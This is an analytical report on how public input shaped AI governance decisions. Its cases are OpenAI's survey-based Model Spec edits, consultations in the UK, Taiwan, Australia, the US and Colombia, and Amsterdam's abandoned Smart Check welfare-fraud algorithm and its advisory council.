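One of the researchers' two methods for finding possible edits was automated. A reasoning model analyzed the cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, together with the participants' reasons, and proposed new wording. The ranker then applied the new wording, and the method selected the edits that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. One version gave the reasoning model large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, and another gave it one conversation at a time to find subtler problems. The two versions produced many of the same proposals, but this is weaker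 confirmation than it seems because both relied on the same ranker. If the ranker had misread a rule, either version could have proposed wording that merely corrected the misreading.

In the other method, a researcher reviewed the participants' preferences as a whole and drafted the edits. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported the purpose of each edit, contradicted it or didn't address it. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would value an answer that recognised an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But this method takes much more human work, and OpenAI hopes to consult more people in future.

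The October 2025 Spec tells the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. In one sample conversation, a user who has lost his job and can't pay the rent asks where he can buy a rope, and the model should offer support instead of naming a shop. The survey was not necessarily the reason for this guidance, because OpenAI was also taking advice from mental health experts, who guided an update to GPT-5 that same month, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

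Neither method involved going back to the participants. OpenAI says it didn't check its final proposals with them, so its interpretation may not match what they meant. It also says the only way to be sure would be to ask people directly about a proposed change and its effects on the model. A short second survey could have done this, at least for the two or three most important proposals.

### Who approved the changes

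OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. The reviewers weighed participants' preferences against product changes already under way, the company's safety policy, and practical limits such as whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends. They also considered risks that the survey couldn't reveal, such as mass manipulation. The researchers kept revising the proposals during the review.

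In its 2026 account of the process, OpenAI says that any employee can comment on the Spec or propose changes, and that a broad group from across the company approves the final version. Legal and communications staff also give input. One of OpenAI's goals for the Spec is to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. This is a reasonable concern for a company, but participants could not know how much it would count against their preferences, and OpenAI describes no level of public support that would have obliged it to adopt a proposal.

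The survey is L1 on the Democracy Levels scale, but OpenAI explained its decisions afterwards better than many organisations do. It published the participants' responses as a dataset and reported which proposals it had and hadn't adopted, with reasons. That comes close to keeping the promise at the "consult" level of the IAP2 spectrum.

### Political persuasion

One edit OpenAI adopted concerns political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the post, gives the wording before and after. The old text allowed general persuasive political content as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of topic, politician, party or campaign.

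On 12 September 2025, 16 days after the post, OpenAI announced a new version of the Spec and credited the public input with several improvements. The edited wording about politicians and parties appears in the October text. It belongs to a root rule, so even the top of the hierarchy was open to some public input. But the edit is a clarification, because the old rule already allowed general persuasion. In practice, it gives a model less basis for refusing a user who wants a speech in favour of a named candidate.

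Many participants favoured letting the model tailor political content to particular people. This would have been a change of principle, and OpenAI rejected it. The company's reason was the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals, according to both OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary.

Under the rule that OpenAI kept, if a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, it may give him only information relevant to his interests and the general case for the other side. OpenAI argues that if the model tailored its arguments to him, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The rule may seem overprotective in his case, since he is asking to have his own views challenged.

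That is a strong reason, and it concerns a kind of harm that the survey was bad at detecting. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a single tailored argument looks harmless, but the danger comes from millions of them and falls on voters who may never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that the study wasn't designed to bring out broader social effects, and concludes that consequential changes need more deliberation and expert input.

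But OpenAI designed the study, so it could have told participants about large-scale targeting and then asked them again, as a citizen panel would have done. If they had changed their minds, OpenAI could have kept its rule with public support. Or they might have proposed a compromise, such as allowing tailored arguments for users who had confirmed their identity. Instead, OpenAI treated the survey's limits as a reason to set aside what participants preferred.

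OpenAI's usage policies, which restrict what customers may do with the models, were another barrier. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* rule out individualised campaign messages even if a human checks each one before it goes out. If OpenAI had changed the Spec as participants wanted, campaigns still would not have been allowed to use the resulting messages.

A rule in the Spec does not guarantee that models will follow it. In *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 averaged 79% for following the company's rules but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. The audit's main scores call for some caution because each developer's own models judged how well its models followed its rules. And gpt-4.1 came out before the survey edits, so its score doesn't measure their effect. OpenAI's own tests, released in March 2026, indicate that newer models follow the Spec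 better, though OpenAI acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by recent rules.

### Erotica for adults

Sexual content is a useful test of influence because OpenAI and the participants wanted roughly the same thing. After the first Spec appeared in 2024, many users and developers told OpenAI they supported a "grown-up mode". In the survey, a large share of participants favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI replied that it already intended this but needed more research and product work to do it responsibly. OpenAI left the rule unchanged for the time being.

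Two months later, the Model Spec still contained the rule. Under it, if a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model should write about the tension between them and leave out the explicit detail. In a note beside the rule, OpenAI says it is exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings while continuing to forbid sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. The note cites the support people expressed for a grown-up mode after the 2024 release, but doesn't mention the survey.

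If OpenAI later lifts the rule, the decision will match what participants wanted, but that will be poor evidence that they influenced it, because the company had the same aim before it asked them. The survey might have made OpenAI more confident that people outside its user base agreed, or led it to give the work higher priority, but the published record doesn't show either. Participants also couldn't set a deadline. A company gives up very little by deferring a change without setting a date, and for a user who wants the feature now, the deferral has the same effect as a rejection.

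The case for waiting is that participants compared stories without having to weigh the risks. OpenAI gives this example among the study's limitations, saying that people judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. An adult can sensibly want explicit fiction for himself and also want the company to keep it from a 14-year-old, but the ranking exercise could record only the first preference.

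OpenAI has since written rules on both of these concerns. The October 2025 update added a root-level section that discourages emotional reliance on the model. In December, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse sexualised roleplay with them, and in August 2026 it clarified how the model should handle relational interactions with teenagers. These protections would make it easier to allow erotica for adults, although OpenAI had plenty of other reasons for them. OpenAI's announcements of the three updates don't mention a change to the rule on erotica.

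However, the Spec's text doesn't fully determine what users can get. The ban on erotica is a system-level rule, so OpenAI, but not developers or users, can override it with a message to the model without rewriting the rule, for example for users whose age it has checked. If the ban had been a guideline, adults could have lifted it by asking, and the survey would have made little difference.

### Updates after the survey

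Between September 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI's announcements credited only the September 2025 update to the survey method. The announcements of the next three updates, on well-being, teenagers and the model's handling of false premises, did not mention a public survey. In March 2026, OpenAI said it usually changes the Spec in response to public feedback, problems that its staff notice, changes in safety policy, and new capabilities and products. It said that many changes since 2024 had come from public feedback, which includes comment forms and published criticism as well as organised surveys. It also said it was investing in the survey method, but it reported no second round.

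OpenAI called the 2025 study a first iteration and said it wanted to include more people, but it didn't name any future decision on which it would have to consult them. Under the Spec's red-line principles, humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped, but OpenAI's staff still decide when to ask the public and which rules to ask about.

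## Government consultations on AI and online fraud: the United Kingdom, Taiwan and three calls for comment

Governments also consult people about AI and, like OpenAI, are usually free to disregard the answers. But unlike OpenAI, which can change the Model Spec without anyone else's consent, a government often needs a parliament to pass a law. People who fail to persuade a ministry can then try legislators, as Britain's creative industries did in a dispute over copyright.

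### Calls for comment in Australia, the United States and Colombia

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three open calls for comment. Australia's industry department asked how to support responsible AI. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about AI models that developers release for anyone to download. Colombia's science ministry asked for views on a draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI.

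| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call open | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 510 (447 published) | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of those published | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |
| Government's reply | A response in January 2024 that linked some comments to planned measures | A report in July 2024 that mentioned the comments but not their effect | A final roadmap six days after the call closed, with no changes marked |

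Academics and people from the private sector sent 60 of the 73 responses to Colombia's call, and civil society organisations sent only three. The ministry released the draft two days before the call opened but didn't link to it in the announcement, and one respondent reported difficulty finding it. In the United States, most respondents were individuals, but Aaronson and Moreno think they were mainly people who already had a stake in the debate over open models. NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

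Australia made more of an effort to consult people. Its department also held 12 roundtables and town halls with 549 participants in total, though it didn't publish who they were. The call coincided with a royal commission's report on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used automated tools to reclaim welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to comment. Their categories of respondents don't show whether the scheme had affected any of them.

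Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments had a real exchange with its citizens. The governments did little to advertise the calls beyond their usual channels, and the background material mostly suited people who already knew the subject. On a modified version of the IAP2 spectrum, all three consulted people and acknowledged their comments, but none was "responsive". Aaronson and Moreno also count the low turnout, less than 1% of each population, as a failure. Turnout is a poor measure, though, because 500 different arguments would be more useful than a million copies of one letter.

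The researchers listed the respondents, sorted them by how they described themselves, and checked whether each government had shown that it used the comments. This method can establish who took part and whether a government explained how it used the comments, but not whether the comments influenced policy. Officials may change a policy after reading a comment and never mention it, or credit the public with something they had already planned.

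The evidence is best for Colombia, where both a draft and a final version exist. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry told them by email that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. Six days is not much time for that, but a line-by-line comparison of the two texts could test the claim. For the United States, no comparable draft shows what NTIA would have recommended without the comments.

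Australia may be an exception to Aaronson and Moreno's conclusion that no government changed its policy. In its response to the comments, the Australian government announced a temporary expert group to help design safeguards for AI, and linked the decision to submissions that had asked for specialised oversight. The group operated until the end of September 2024. If the government hadn't planned such a group before the call, the comments had some influence, although setting up another advisory body is an easy concession. Aaronson and Moreno chose countries that publish the comments they receive, so their findings may not hold for governments that keep comments private.

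### The UK's plan for copyright and AI

The UK government published its preferred policy before it asked for views, so its starting position is clear. The dispute was about the data used to train AI models, which includes billions of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. In the UK, anyone who copies copyrighted works for commercial training generally needs permission from the right holder, meaning the creator or whoever now owns the rights. The law has an exception for data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but only for non-commercial research.

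The UK government consulted on four options from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It received 11,520 responses, about 10,100 of them through its online survey. The percentages below come from its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) and cover only the online responses.

| Option | Effect | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright and require developers to get a licence in all cases | 88% |
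| 2 | Let developers copy works for data mining without permission | 0.5% |
| 3 | Allow the same copying unless the right holder opts out, with new rules on transparency (the government's preference) | 3% |

The remaining 1.5% gave no preference. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the preferences of people who answered by email, which raised support for option 0 to 10% and left support for option 3 at 3%.

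About 80 officials read the responses, and the government promised not to use AI for the analysis. More than 3,000 responses followed templates that interested organisations had distributed, so the 88% figure does not show what the British public thought. Respondents from the creative industries, most of whom wanted option 1, far outnumbered those from the technology sector, most of whom wanted option 2 or 3. The government attributed the result partly to the large response from creators.

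### What creators and developers wanted

Creators objected to the opt-out on principle and because they doubted it would work. UK Music, which represents the music industry, said that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". The Creators' Rights Alliance said that opting out could be impossible for creators with many works. Respondents using a template argued that small creators would be the least likely to opt out and the most vulnerable to competition from models trained on their work.

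Developers disagreed about option 3. The trade body techUK said some of its members saw an opt-out as the "minimum bar necessary" for the UK to stay competitive. Google supported a modified version of option 3 and said existing tools, such as a file listing pages that web crawlers should avoid, could give right holders a choice. OpenAI worried that if people could opt out at any time, it would have to check its data before every training run and might have to retrain models. Several developers of large models opposed option 3. They thought an exception with an easy opt-out would have little effect, and they generally preferred option 2.

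The developers' best argument was that British copyright law can't stop them from training on British works abroad. The Startup Coalition said this would happen whether or not right holders opted out, and the UK would merely miss the economic benefit. But if a company can already train its models in the United States, a British copyright exception may not persuade it to move, which weakens the case for changing the law. In its 2026 report, the UK government acknowledged that an exception might not be decisive for many companies. It thought smaller companies might have more use for one, because they find it harder to bear the cost and legal risk of training abroad.

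Both sides had found the same weakness in the government's compromise. If opting out was easy, right holders might withdraw so many works that developers would still need licences, much as they do now. Few small creators would manage a difficult opt-out, so option 3 would then work much like option 2. The government had presented the opt-out as giving creators control and developers access, but it could not say how many works would remain available.

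### Why the government dropped its preference

The creative industries also applied pressure outside the consultation. Squire Patton Boggs' *UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a campaign by well-known names against any change that would allow training without explicit consent. While the consultation was open, Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, wanted to add copyright provisions to it. *AI and Copyright*, by the law firm Wiggin, describes a long "ping-pong" in which the bill passed back and forth between the Lords and the elected House of Commons.

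The Lords didn't get their copyright provisions. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), the government agreed as a compromise to publish an economic assessment of all four options, and a wider report, by 18 March 2026. The act also obliged the government to make proposals on transparency, licensing and enforcement, but it left the choice of policy to ministers.

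Slaughter and May also note that the government had already acknowledged it was a mistake to name a preferred option. In the March 2026 report, the government said it no longer preferred option 3 because of the strong views in the consultation, the gaps in the evidence, and the pace of change in the AI sector and abroad. It had little evidence that reform would attract much investment, and more than 70 copyright cases involving AI had reportedly begun in US courts. It said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would meet its objectives.

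The effects of the consultation, the campaign and the Lords are hard to separate. Organisations campaigning against the plan also wrote many of the responses, so the responses partly reflected the strength of the campaign. The duty to report is easier to trace, because it came from the compromise in Parliament. The Lords could amend and delay the bill, which gave them bargaining power that none of the 11,520 respondents had. The consultation's most distinctive contribution may have been to show that developers were also lukewarm about the opt-out. A press campaign by musicians and writers would not have shown that, though developers could have told ministers privately.

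Without the consultation, the government would probably still have faced the same opponents when it tried to legislate for option 3. But ministers would have known less about why the opt-out might fail, and might have found out only after introducing a bill. Public opposition seems to have changed the government's position, but it is impossible to tell from what the government has published how much of that change came from the consultation.

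Here too, the consultation's influence is easier to see than the uptake of respondents' proposals. Most respondents asked for option 1 and didn't get it. Creators wanted a legal requirement to disclose training data, but the government plans to work with industry on best practice instead. Existing law still protects creators, but many say they can't enforce it against developers who train abroad. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, points out that all options remain open, so an opt-out could return.

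The government moved closer to what respondents wanted on a less prominent question. Since 1988, UK law has protected computer-generated works that have no human author. Most people who answered the question wanted to end this protection, and the government now proposes to do so. Its stated reason is a lack of evidence that the protection is useful, so it could have reached the same conclusion without any responses. The government also planned another consultation for summer 2026, on digital imitations of people's faces and voices.

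### Taiwan's citizen panel

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs brought 447 people together online for an afternoon to discuss AI. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, later described the event as a response to scammers who used generative AI in online advertisements, but the official subject was broader. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a discussion of how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information, deepfakes and forged media, and of whether to rely on self-regulation or government supervision. Fraudulent advertising was one example of the problem but not one of the four topics.

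The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to randomly chosen numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. It selected people from among the respondents to match the population by gender, age and place of residence, and recruited some others directly from digital industries. The participants received balanced briefing material, watched short videos and met in 44 small groups on Stanford's platform, where software managed speaking time. They then asked experts questions. Surveys before and after the event measured whether their views had changed.

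The figures in Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* don't support Tang's description of the group as "statistically the same as the wider polity". About 88% of participants had at least a college degree. The ministry wanted about half of participants to need a computer or the internet for work, to match a national estimate of 53.6% of employees, but 92.7% did. It corrected its survey results for gender, age and region, but not for education. Fewer than one in 100 text messages produced a valid reply, and the people who replied were probably more comfortable with technology than those who didn't. This is a serious gap for a panel on online deception, because people who rarely use computers may find a deepfake harder to recognise.

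Most participants supported nearly every proposal. After the discussion, 89.7% wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated content, 85.5% wanted large fines for platforms that harm the integrity of information by misusing AI, and 79.4% wanted an independent civic group to oversee fact-checking. But 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility for improving information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so many people must have agreed with both. Participants rated each proposal separately on a scale from 0 to 10 and did not have to choose between them.

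Discussion changed most of these figures only slightly, and usually downwards. Support for labels fell by 2.5 percentage points and support for fines by 4.4. The ministry would have got almost the same advice on these points from an ordinary survey. But support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data fell from 83.1% to 55.6%. A survey of the same people without discussion would have missed this drop, which would have given the ministry a reason to reconsider any plan to require disclosure.

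### Taiwan's anti-fraud law

The Cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May 2024, less than seven weeks after the panel met. Large platforms would have to help identify, report and remove fraudulent content or face heavy fines and possibly suspension, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 12 July, as Chung (2024) reported in *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*. The act took effect on 31 July and also covers banks, telecoms companies and online shops, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, a law firm's summary.

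Under the act, social media companies must verify the identities of advertisers and sponsors and draw up fraud prevention measures, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The government has applied the rules for advertising platforms to Facebook, Instagram, Line, TikTok, Google and YouTube. Platforms must also disclose who commissioned and paid for an advertisement. In *Ministry of Digital Affairs Imposes Legal Sanctions on Meta*, the ministry announced fines of NT$50,000 for each of two Facebook advertisements that lacked this information.

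The Ministry of Digital Affairs highlights two parts of the draft law that it considers in line with the public's expectations. One barred platforms from publishing advertisements with fraudulent content. The other required a clear notice on advertisements that show a person's image made with deepfake technology or AI. This notice closely resembles the labels participants supported. But the ministry says only that the event "will also correspond to" the draft, and it doesn't identify any clause that officials added or changed because of the panel.

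Before it sent the text messages, Taiwan's government already intended to act on fraud. In May 2023 the Cabinet announced an updated anti-fraud plan and NT$1.3 billion in extra funding, as Chung and Chin (2023) reported in *Cabinet touts NT$1.3bn to curb fraud*. By that October, platforms had to remove suspected fraudulent investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 for each violation, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Taiwan's Control Yuan, the government's watchdog, describes successive anti-fraud plans and amendments to five laws, followed by a push for four new laws.

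A law also had political support. Taiwan's National Immigration Agency reported that ruling and opposition lawmakers worked together in committee to raise the penalties for large-scale fraud. The panel could still have affected some of the details, such as the notice on AI-generated images, or made ministers more willing to confront foreign platforms. A draft of the law from before 23 March would help to settle whether the panel had any effect. If that draft already contained the notice, the panel agreed with the government on that point and did not change its position.

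The ministry also took the panel's views to international technology companies on 17 April. It reports that the companies were positive about submitting their language models to its AI evaluation centre, which had opened the previous December. They also described tools for detecting and labelling AI content that they had already introduced or were about to introduce. These responses are weak evidence that the panel changed what the companies did.

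### Open calls and selected panels

An open call mostly attracts people who know about it and care enough to reply. In the UK this favoured creators, whose organisations alerted them and wrote template replies. Creators were also affected people with a great deal to lose, so it would be wrong to dismiss their answers as lobbying. But an open call underrepresents people who have less at stake or don't know they have anything at stake. Someone who might one day use a better British medical AI, for example, is unlikely to answer a consultation on copyright. The UK government acknowledged that responses from AI users might not reflect all the sectors that use the technology.

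A selected panel makes it much harder for an interest group to dominate by numbers, because sending Taiwan's ministry 3,000 template responses would not have secured the group 3,000 seats. But the organiser still chooses the questions and the selection criteria. Taiwan's ministry selected participants by gender, age and residence, not by whether they had lost money to a fraudulent advertisement.

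Panel members also have little power afterwards. Taiwan's participants were strangers who met for an afternoon, and they had no organisation to notice if the ministry ignored them. Britain's creative industries had allies in Parliament and could keep campaigning for a year after the consultation closed. That probably explains much of why there is better evidence of influence from the open call than from the panel, even though the panel represented the population better. The comparison is limited because British ministers had proposed something most respondents opposed, while Taiwan's panel largely supported what its government was already doing.

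The two methods could complement each other. Britain could have used its open call to collect arguments about opt-outs, then asked a citizen panel to hear from creators and developers and choose among the four options. Taiwan could have shown its panel the draft anti-fraud law and asked which clauses to change. The public still would not have had a decision right, but each step would have produced a specific recommendation that outsiders could compare with what the government did next.

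## Welfare recipients and Amsterdam's fraud-screening algorithm

While Taiwan's ministry consulted the general public, Amsterdam consulted the people its planned AI system would screen, through a standing council of benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 this Participation Council advised the city to abandon the system. The city removed some of the variables the members had objected to, continued the project for another 20 months, tried the system on real applicants, and then abandoned it because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The council's advice probably wasn't the reason for that decision.

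### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank records or summon the applicant to city hall, and they sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account of the city's algorithm project by journalists from three outlets.

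In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find real errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. As Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains, recipients have to pay back anything they weren't entitled to, so catching an error early can spare them a debt.

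The city also knew how badly such a project could go. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once scored applicants partly on gender, neighbourhood and parenthood.

Smart Check used 15 characteristics of an applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender and nationality, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to find which characteristics tended to go with a problem. It then gave each new application a risk score and flagged those scoring above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether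 the flag was justified, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit, so a flag didn't lead to automatic rejection.

If caseworkers had treated a group unfairly in the past, the model could reproduce that pattern from its training data. The data also contained far too many suspicious cases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical part of the journalists' investigation, found that over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

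### What the Participation Council could do

In December 2015, the city council set up a Participation Council of up to 15 members through an ordinance, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015). At least a third of the seats were for people who received benefits or sheltered employment, and the rest were for organisations that represented them, including trade unions. People who held seats as recipients could therefore be a minority.

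The Participation Council could advise the city's executive, the mayor and aldermen, with or without being asked. The executive had to weigh the advice "expressly" in its decisions, a duty OpenAI and Anthropic didn't have towards the people they surveyed. But the ordinance didn't oblige the executive to follow the advice or to give reasons for rejecting it, so this is still L1 on the Democracy Levels scale.

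City staff first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, told the journalists that "everyone was against it". In March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", and its members took no further part in developing Smart Check.

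Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises their objections, and the later history shows what the city did about each.

| What the Participation Council objected to | What the city did |
|---|---|
| Variables such as year of birth, which it considered discriminatory | Removed age and other variables from the model |
| Processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities | Took more care to show responsible use of the data, but still planned to score every application |
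| Using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control | Published details of Smart Check in 2023, but didn't ask the city council to vote before the pilot |
| The experiment as a whole | Continued |

The removal of age is fairly good evidence that the Participation Council influenced the model. Its members saw a version that used year of birth and specifically objected to that variable, and the later model didn't use it. Both the city and the journalists credit the council with the change. But the city was also testing for bias and taking advice from Deloitte and its own data protection officer, so it might have dropped age anyway. The effect on applicants is harder to determine, because Lighthouse Reports could compare the model before and after a later correction for bias, but not before and after the city removed these variables.

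The objection about personal data was harder to meet by adjusting the model. The Participation Council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone was disproportionate. The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application and that a better screening method would bother fewer honest people. That reply is weaker if one thinks a computed risk score is more intrusive than a caseworker reading the same form. Henk Kroon, who helps recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, thought the score was worse in at least one way, because officials could hide behind "digital walls" when someone disputed a mistake.

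### Bias in the first model

In May 2022, two months after receiving the advice, the city's analysts tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Human experts then rechecked the flagged applications, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants and men. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship for investigation than Dutch citizens. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

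The analysts also checked the caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

These results depend on how bias is defined. The city compared the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports puts this share at 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch applicants under the original model. Another measure is the share of flags that were wrong. This was 33% for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch applicants, so by this measure the model was biased against the Dutch. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, a correction that narrows one gap tends to widen the other.

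The city chose the first measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a reasonable choice, but it rested on values, and recipients would have had something useful to say about it. Neither the city's account nor the journalists' mentions anyone asking the Participation Council which measure to use. By withdrawing before the May test, the council's members also gave up any part in deciding how to correct the bias, although staying might have lent their name to a project they thought should not exist.

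To correct the bias, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse among cases that hadn't. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and suspicion. In tests, the gap in false flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the analysts corrected only for nationality, and the model's bias against full-time parents got worse.

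### The pilot of 2023

Amsterdam's city council learned about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said officials were informing the city council rather than asking it to vote. The Participation Council had complained about a lack of democratic control a year earlier, and its advice on this point seems to have had very little effect.

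The pilot ran between April and August 2023, though sources disagree about the exact months. The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias returned, but in the other direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the model was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. If both Lighthouse findings are right, needless investigations must have increased.

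The journalists' account is more convincing because they published their figures, which came from tests that city staff ran on the city's own data. The city's summary gives no figures. However, the journalists had to trust the city, which couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. A fair comparison was also difficult because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

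Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many applicants because it had trained on data full of suspicious cases, which made the 0.56 threshold too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain, and a higher threshold might not have removed it.

### Who stopped Smart Check, and why

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had been advising the city on its AI systems for nearly two years when he saw the plan in February 2023. He warned that correcting for nationality could leave other groups exposed, such as migrant women or those in certain postal codes. In early November, after the pilot, he advised the city to stop. He thought the algorithm would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify the risk.

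Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found a pilot with "enormous bias" very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Council members asked for a technical briefing, received it in March 2024, and agreed with his decision on 17 April.

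The concerns behind this decision only partly overlapped with those of the Participation Council (Participatieraad), although Openresearch.amsterdam says they "also reflected" the council's concerns. The council had three objections, two of which would have applied even to a perfectly unbiased model. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check over the remaining objection, based on evidence that didn't exist when the council gave its advice.

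By the spring of 2023, the Participation Council had advised the city to stop, but test results were encouraging and the city went ahead. Judging by that decision, it would probably have continued again if the pilot had gone well. The advice may still have made the alderman more sensitive to signs of bias, or given his potential critics something to quote, but there is little evidence of either.

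Other causes were closer in time. Besides de Zwart's recommendation, Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* mentions mounting political pressure. The municipal auditor had also just urged the mayor and aldermen to decide for themselves whether algorithms were fair, and to discuss with the city council how certain they needed to be that an algorithm was free of bias. The mayor and aldermen agreed to both in an October 2023 letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, which also called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary. The letter doesn't name Smart Check, but it committed them to looking harder at the kind of problem the pilot had found.

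De Koning doubts that the Participation Council would have supported any version of the system. He told the journalists there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system, and that its members feared another scandal. He may be right, but he joined the team after the members had withdrawn and the analysts had reweighted the data, and one can assess the reasons in the members' letter without knowing how they felt. If city staff expected a refusal whatever they offered, they could use the consultation to improve the model but not to win the members' consent.

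### The end of the Participation Council

On 12 December 2023, within weeks of the alderman's announcement, the mayor and aldermen proposed abolishing the Participation Council, and the city council agreed on 24 January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the abolition to an evaluation that found the system wasn't working properly. Although the timing looks suspicious, there is no evidence that the city was punishing the members for their advice, which was almost two years old and which the alderman had, in effect, just followed. The Participation Council therefore no longer existed when the city council took its final decision on Smart Check in April.

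For about a year the city consulted client organisations without a standing body. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) then created a replacement with six to 12 members. The new body gets more practical help, including staff who explain policy and draft its advice, but like the old one, it can only advise. Former members of the Participation Council can't join. The city presents this as a way to give other people a turn, but it also excludes everyone with experience of reviewing Smart Check. In October 2025 the city opened membership to experts and former recipients, while aiming to keep at least six seats for current recipients or their organisations, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025).

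### If the Participation Council had had a veto

A veto in March 2022 would have spared nearly 1,600 applicants from a trial of a biased model, and some of them from a needless investigation. It would also have saved part of the cost, which the city puts at roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte, though the city had already spent some of that money.

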